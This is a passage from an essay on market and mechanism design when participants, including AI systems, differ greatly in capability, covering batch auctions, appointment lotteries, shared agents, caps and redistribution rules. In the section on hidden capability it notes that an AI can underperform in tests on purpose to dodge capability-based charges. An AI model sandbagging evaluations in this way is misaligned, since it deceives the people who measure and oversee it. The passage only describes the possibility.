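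Human controllers offer some hope. They may have families and friends outside the group, and many would find it unbearable to impoverish everyone else. If many people share control, they can also restrain each other. LeCun's view assumes first that developers can reliably give a very capable system the goals they intend. Even if they can, people without control of AI have to rely on those who have it, or on laws still strong enough to bind the controllers.

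## Whether rules can offset unequal capability and stay neutral

As long as governments and developers can still enforce rules against the most capable participants, they can use rules to offset their advantage. They can remove the contest in which capability is an advantage, give everyone similar capability, or treat the most capable differently. This is hard to do without breaking the four rules of credible neutrality: a mechanism should not name specific people or outcomes, should run in public where anyone can check it, should be simple, and should rarely change.

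When Boston adopted deferred acceptance for school assignment, it removed a contest in strategy, because parents no longer gained by ranking schools strategically. Economists have proposed a similar remedy for contests in speed.

### The race to reach the exchange

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, processing orders one at a time as they arrive. This treats everyone alike but rewards whoever is fastest. Suppose a trading firm is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when public news makes them worth £10.04. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. If another firm's order arrives before the cancellation, that firm makes £40 at the seller's expense.

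Being fast does not protect the seller much. If ten equally fast firms see the news at the same moment and nine of them try to buy, the seller has only a one in ten chance of cancelling its offer first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed these losses on the design of the market. Firms that post offers cover the losses by charging everyone slightly more to trade. Each firm also gains by being slightly faster than its rivals, so they all pay for microwave links and computers next to the exchange, and none stays ahead for long.

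Ordinary market records omit orders that fail, so researchers could not see who had lost a race, or even that there had been one. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. They covered 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, and found that:

- The average company in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
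- The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had actually arrived slightly later, but small random delays inside the exchange put it ahead.
- Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares.
- Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six firms won 82%.

The average race was worth only about £2, but the races cost investors about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the firms were competing for around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They conclude that the races need not worry ordinary households but do matter to large investors, whose costs for immediate trades would be 17% lower without them.

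### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges should instead hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Each auction works as follows:

1. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive during the interval, without regard to which came first.
2. It finds the price at which the number of shares that people want to buy matches the number that others want to sell.
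3. Everyone who offered to pay more or accept less than this price trades at it. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange divides the shares among them in proportion to the size of their orders.

In the example, the seller now has a twentieth of a second on average to cancel, which is thousands of times longer than the usual winning margin. If it fails to cancel, the nine buyers outbid each other, which pushes the price close to £10.04, and the seller loses almost nothing. A firm that is 5 millionths of a second faster than its rivals benefits from its speed only when the news arrives at the very end of the interval, about one time in 20,000.

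This remedy passes all four tests of credible neutrality. It doesn't single out any participant, anyone can check the calculation, and the only number to choose is the length of the interval. It also protects people who are far slower than any machine, as long as several machines receive the same news and bid against each other. But if only one trader understands what the news means, it can still buy at £10.00 and keep the whole £40. Batch auctions stop traders from competing on speed but not on understanding, where a superhuman optimizer might have its largest advantage.

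Critics object that the auctions slow the market down. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that no new price can form between auctions, so prices reflect news late. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders have to wait and cannot be sure that their orders will go through. These drawbacks seem small when the interval is a tenth of a second, but they would grow if an exchange lengthened it to give people time to think.

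The best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with Korean ones. After the switch, traders who posted offers lost more to better-timed orders, and overall trading costs rose. Costs rose mostly in the busiest stocks and did not change in the least traded third of the sample. Prices did not become clearly more or less accurate.

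Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), which used Hong Kong for comparison, reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and that investors saved at least NT$550 million a year. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an interest in the answer, and its savings estimate is weak. The firm inferred trading costs from short-term price movements, which fell only from 0.0147% to 0.0139% while the pandemic was disrupting every market. Indriawan and colleagues' result is more convincing because they measured costs more directly, from the unfilled orders left after each auction.

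However, newer research that Aldridge cites found that continuous trading improved liquidity and pricing for small and medium-sized companies. Faster traders captured more of those gains, and individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more. Taiwan's interval was also five seconds rather than a tenth of a second, so its experience probably overstates the delay that the proposed auctions would cause.

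### Why exchanges have been slow to adopt them

According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. One reason is that exchanges profit from the race for speed. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024) argues that competition keeps their trading fees low, so they make their profits by selling faster connections and data. Exchanges also earn more when people trade more, and Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading. A neutral and effective remedy can therefore go unused because the people who would have to adopt it benefit from the contest.

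Auctions are growing alongside continuous trading. Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) puts them at 7.9% of European share trading, up from 5.2% a year earlier. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* reports that volume in the company's own U.S. auctions rose 109% in 2025. OneChronos, a newer auction venue, says it handled an average of $12.66 billion of American shares a day in January (Lambert, *OneChronos Launches Auction-Based FX Platform*, 2026).

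Most of the European auctions differ from the original proposal. A-Team Insight reports that they usually start when an order arrives that could find a match, rather than at fixed times. When the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reviewed them in 2019, 99.9% of orders were also tied to prices set elsewhere, mostly in continuous markets. Such auctions can protect their users, but they could not replace the markets that set their prices. The investor group Better Finance (2026) notes that continuous trading on the EU's regulated markets fell from about 35% of turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025, and stresses that investors depend on visible trading for reliable prices.

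### A lottery for appointments

The same idea works without prices. Many government offices release free appointments online, such as those for visas or driving licences, and give them to whoever books first. Scalpers use software to book them under invented names. When a customer pays, the scalper cancels the booking and instantly rebooks the slot in the customer's name.

In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (2021), Rustamdjan Hakimov, Christian-Philipp Heller, Dorothea Kübler and Morimitsu Kurino proposed that the office collect applications for a set period and then draw names at random. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw, so a scalper can't pass it to a particular customer. If 100 people apply for 20 slots, each has a 20% chance, and paying a scalper to apply would not improve that chance. In their laboratory experiment, scalpers made money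 under the first-come-first-served system when demand was high enough, but not under the lottery.

The lottery works only if the office checks names at the appointment, because otherwise people could enter many times. It also ignores urgency, so someone who has to travel next week gets the same chance as someone planning for next year, though an office could reserve some slots for emergencies.

Many contests are harder to remove because they do something useful. Bitcoin could not replace mining with a free lottery, since anyone could enter under a million names. Mining prevents this because computing power costs money. Sometimes a designer can only move the contest, as Ethereum did when proposer-builder separation shifted the work of building blocks from validators to specialists.

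### Giving everyone the same agent

If a contest has to stay, designers can try to make the players more equal. A marketplace or government could give every user an equally good agent to close the gap found in Project Deal.

Since 1963, American states have had to provide a lawyer for anyone facing a serious criminal charge who can't afford one, but richer defendants can still hire a better lawyer. Giving every user of a marketplace a free AI agent would likewise set a minimum, but some users could still bring a better agent, and the price two sides agree on depends on how their agents compare. The marketplace could require everyone to use its own agent, but some users would ask a better model to write their instructions. In the University of Chicago's car sale experiment, the instructions mattered more than the choice of model.

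If everyone used the same agent, its provider would represent both sides of every deal and know the lowest price each seller would accept. Outsiders would find it hard to check that the agent was neutral, because nobody can read a model's parameters and confirm that it bargains equally hard for all its users. The provider would have to replace the agent often to keep up with private alternatives, and each new version would be another chance to favour someone. Independent testers could at least swap the two sides' identities in simulated deals and see whether the results changed.

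### Forcing technology to spread

Vitalik Buterin's 2025 proposals to speed up diffusion, the spread of skills and ideas, take a broader approach. He cites existing policies such as the EU's requirement that devices use a standard USB-C charging port, and bans on the non-compete agreements that stop workers from taking their skills to a rival. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology with the public.

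Another of his proposals is adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow for making products that connect to a company's products without its permission. A familiar example is cheap printer ink from another manufacturer, and a newer one would be an AI agent that compares prices on shopping sites whose owners want to block it. A law protecting such products lets customers keep using a dominant service while escaping some of the owner's control.

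Rules that require companies to share technology with rivals can discourage invention. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a chip design that would earn $30 million a year until rivals copied it. If the company expects to have the design to itself for five years, it would earn $150 million and make a profit. If it has to share the design after two years, it would earn only $60 million and probably won't start. Governments could allow a longer delay before sharing, but that would give the leading company more time to get further ahead.

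Sharing a technology also does not equalise the resources needed to use it. Anyone can download an openly released AI model, but a company with a million chips can run far more copies than a person with one. If everyone has to share, the most capable participant also gets everyone else's ideas, and it can study and combine them faster than the others can study its own.

A more serious objection is that sharing would also spread dangerous abilities. For example, a strict duty to share would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to publish the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026. Buterin's answer is to develop and openly share protective technology, such as better computer security, to make a world with many capable actors less dangerous. This would work best where defence is easier than attack. It is less reassuring for smart contracts, where AI agents have been better at exploiting flaws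 than at repairing them.

Governments could require companies to share only what is safe to disclose, but someone would have to decide what that is. Outsiders could not easily check the decision, particularly if the reasons for it were dangerous to publish. Buterin's tax has a similar weakness, because an official has to judge how proprietary each product is. A rule about charging ports avoids the problem, since anyone can look at a phone and see whether it complies.

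### Caps and progressive charges

Designers can also limit the most capable participants directly. In the earlier example of eleven Bitcoin miners, one pays half as much for computing power as the other ten. The table shows the results of the same model when no miner may hold more than 20% of the computing power. Profits and spending are percentages of the total reward.

| | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
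| Cheap miner's share | 52.4% | 20.0% |
| Share of each other miner | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Cheap miner's profit | 27.4% | 10.8% |
| Profit of each other miner | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Total spending on mining | 70% | 83% |

The cap almost triples the other miners' profits, but they gain much less than the low-cost miner loses. Its profit falls by about 17 percentage points, and the others together gain only 4. The remaining 13 go to extra costs, because less efficient machines do more of the mining.

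As with quadratic voting, a large participant could use several names to escape a cap or a charge whose rate rises with size. Both rules therefore need something like proof of personhood, or a legal system that can find out who owns each company.

Handicaps give weaker participants a head start, like the two extra stones that helped Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo at Go. The US Federal Communications Commission similarly gives small businesses a discount when it auctions radio frequencies. In an auction that ended in January 2015, two companies with little revenue won licences for $13.3 billion and claimed discounts of $3.3 billion. Most of their money came from Dish Network, a large satellite television company. The bid amounts were public, but the commission found only after an investigation that Dish effectively controlled both companies, so it refused the discounts.

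### How much redistribution will people accept?

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that used AI to design a rule for players with unequal resources. People played in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 in some groups and less in others. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

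Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and each contributes half. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. If the rule pays people in proportion to the amount they contributed, the rich player gets 8 coins and the others get 1.6 each. If it pays them in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, everyone gets 3.2. The poorer players then do much better, but the rich player, who put in 5 coins, loses 1.8.

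The researchers trained an AI to find a rule that would win the votes of simulated players, and then tested the rule on new groups of people. The rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their money they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. People preferred it to equal division by 66% to 34%, and to payment based on the amount contributed by 61% to 39%. It narrowly beat payment based on the fraction contributed, with 54.5% of the vote, and had no reliable lead over that rule when inequality was greatest.

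Koster and colleagues also trained an AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When resources were unequal, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. 57% of people preferred the original AI's rule. A majority therefore can't take as much as it likes from a participant whose contribution it needs. The same limit applies to an AI company that can move to another country or a skilled trader who can leave for another exchange.

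### Rules that depend on hidden capability

The experimenters knew how many coins each player had because they had handed them out, but a real participant might hide what they have. Suppose the fund pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, and the three poorer players contribute both of theirs. A rich player who admits to having 10 coins does best by contributing nothing and keeping all 10. If that player passed as someone with 2 coins and contributed both, they would get 3.2 back and finish with 11.2, while appearing as generous as everyone else.

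Capability is even harder to measure than money. An AI can hide its capability in tests, just as golfers can play badly on purpose to get a more generous handicap. A charge on capability also gives developers a reason to keep their best system out of the tests.

The economist James Mirrlees studied a version of this problem in 1971. A government that wanted to reduce inequality would ideally tax people on their ability to earn, because they could not lower such a tax by working less. But it can't observe ability, so it taxes income instead, which discourages some people from working. Designers of other mechanisms face the same choice. Results, such as the rewards an account has won, are much easier to check than capability, but a charge on results also falls on people who succeeded through effort or luck.

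### Are these rules still neutral?

One test of neutrality, introduced earlier, is whether swapping two participants' inputs swaps their outcomes. A progressive income tax passes if income counts as an input, since two people who exchanged incomes would also exchange tax bills. A golf handicap passes if past scores count as an input. A rule that charged Dish Network extra by name would fail. So whether a rule can treat more capable participants differently and stay neutral depends partly on which facts about them it may use as inputs.

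A general rule can still have obvious targets. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on companies above certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users. It names no company, but only six qualified when the European Commission first applied it in 2023, and most of them were easy to predict.

In his Nakamoto essay, Buterin defends simple rules by arguing that a designer with only one or two numbers to choose can favour a broad group, such as the rich, but not a narrow one. That is true when many participants are near the threshold and nobody knows who will cross it later. But if one superhuman optimizer is far ahead of everyone else, any threshold between it and the rest singles it out as effectively as naming it would. A corrective rule that looks impartial therefore becomes harder to write as the gap in capability widens.

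Buterin does not think neutrality should always win, however. He distinguishes between narrow and broad neutrality. A blockchain that pays every miner the same reward per block and pays developers nothing is narrowly neutral, because it treats all miners alike and all developers alike. But it is not broadly neutral, because it funds mining generously and does not fund software development, which may matter more. He calls it a fallacy to insist that anything that can't be done with complete neutrality should not be done at all.

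Supporters of handicaps can extend this argument. An auction that treats a company with a thousand agents the same as a person is narrowly neutral, but it serves the company much better. Opponents can reply that broad neutrality has no simple test. Someone has to decide which needs a system neglects and how much help they deserve, and credible neutrality was meant to protect people from that kind of discretion. A powerful company could also appeal to broad neutrality to ask for help against a more efficient rival.

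The disagreement is easier to manage if a mistake can't do lasting harm. Buterin suggests letting rules that are not fully neutral expire unless people renew them, funding them from a limited source, or applying them only in a part of the system that people can leave. A discount for weaker bidders could, for example, last two years and have a fixed budget. These limits give up some of the stability that credible neutrality calls for, but they restrict how much the designer can give to friends.

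### When everyone gains

There is also a case for leaving unequal results alone. Suppose ten people earn 10 each under a rule that keeps them equal. Under a freer rule, the most capable earns 400 and the other nine earn 20 each. Rejecting the freer rule because of the inequality would leave those nine with half as much income. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that unequal results can come entirely from free choices, as when a million fans each pay a little to watch a basketball star. He argued that the state would have to keep interfering with such choices to keep everyone equal.

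But a third rule might give the most capable person 250 and the others 30 each. Everyone also gains from this rule compared with equality, so that comparison does not settle which of the two unequal rules to choose. John Rawls argued in 1971 that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible, which favours the third rule. Nozick would ask how each rule produced its results and whether it violated anyone's rights.

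Aquilina and colleagues note that stock trading became clearly cheaper as machines replaced people on trading floors, so investors gained even though six firms won most of the races. Continuous electronic trading looks good for nearly everyone when compared with the old trading floors, but it may still cost large investors money unnecessarily when compared with batch auctions.

The case for accepting inequality is weaker for things in fixed supply. In the example, the nine people earning 20 have twice their old income, but the tenth can now outbid all of them together for land. The case is weaker still if money buys influence over the rules, because the winner of one fair contest can then change the rules of the next in their own favor. A designer could accept very unequal incomes and still limit what money can buy, for instance by giving each verified person one vote regardless of wealth.
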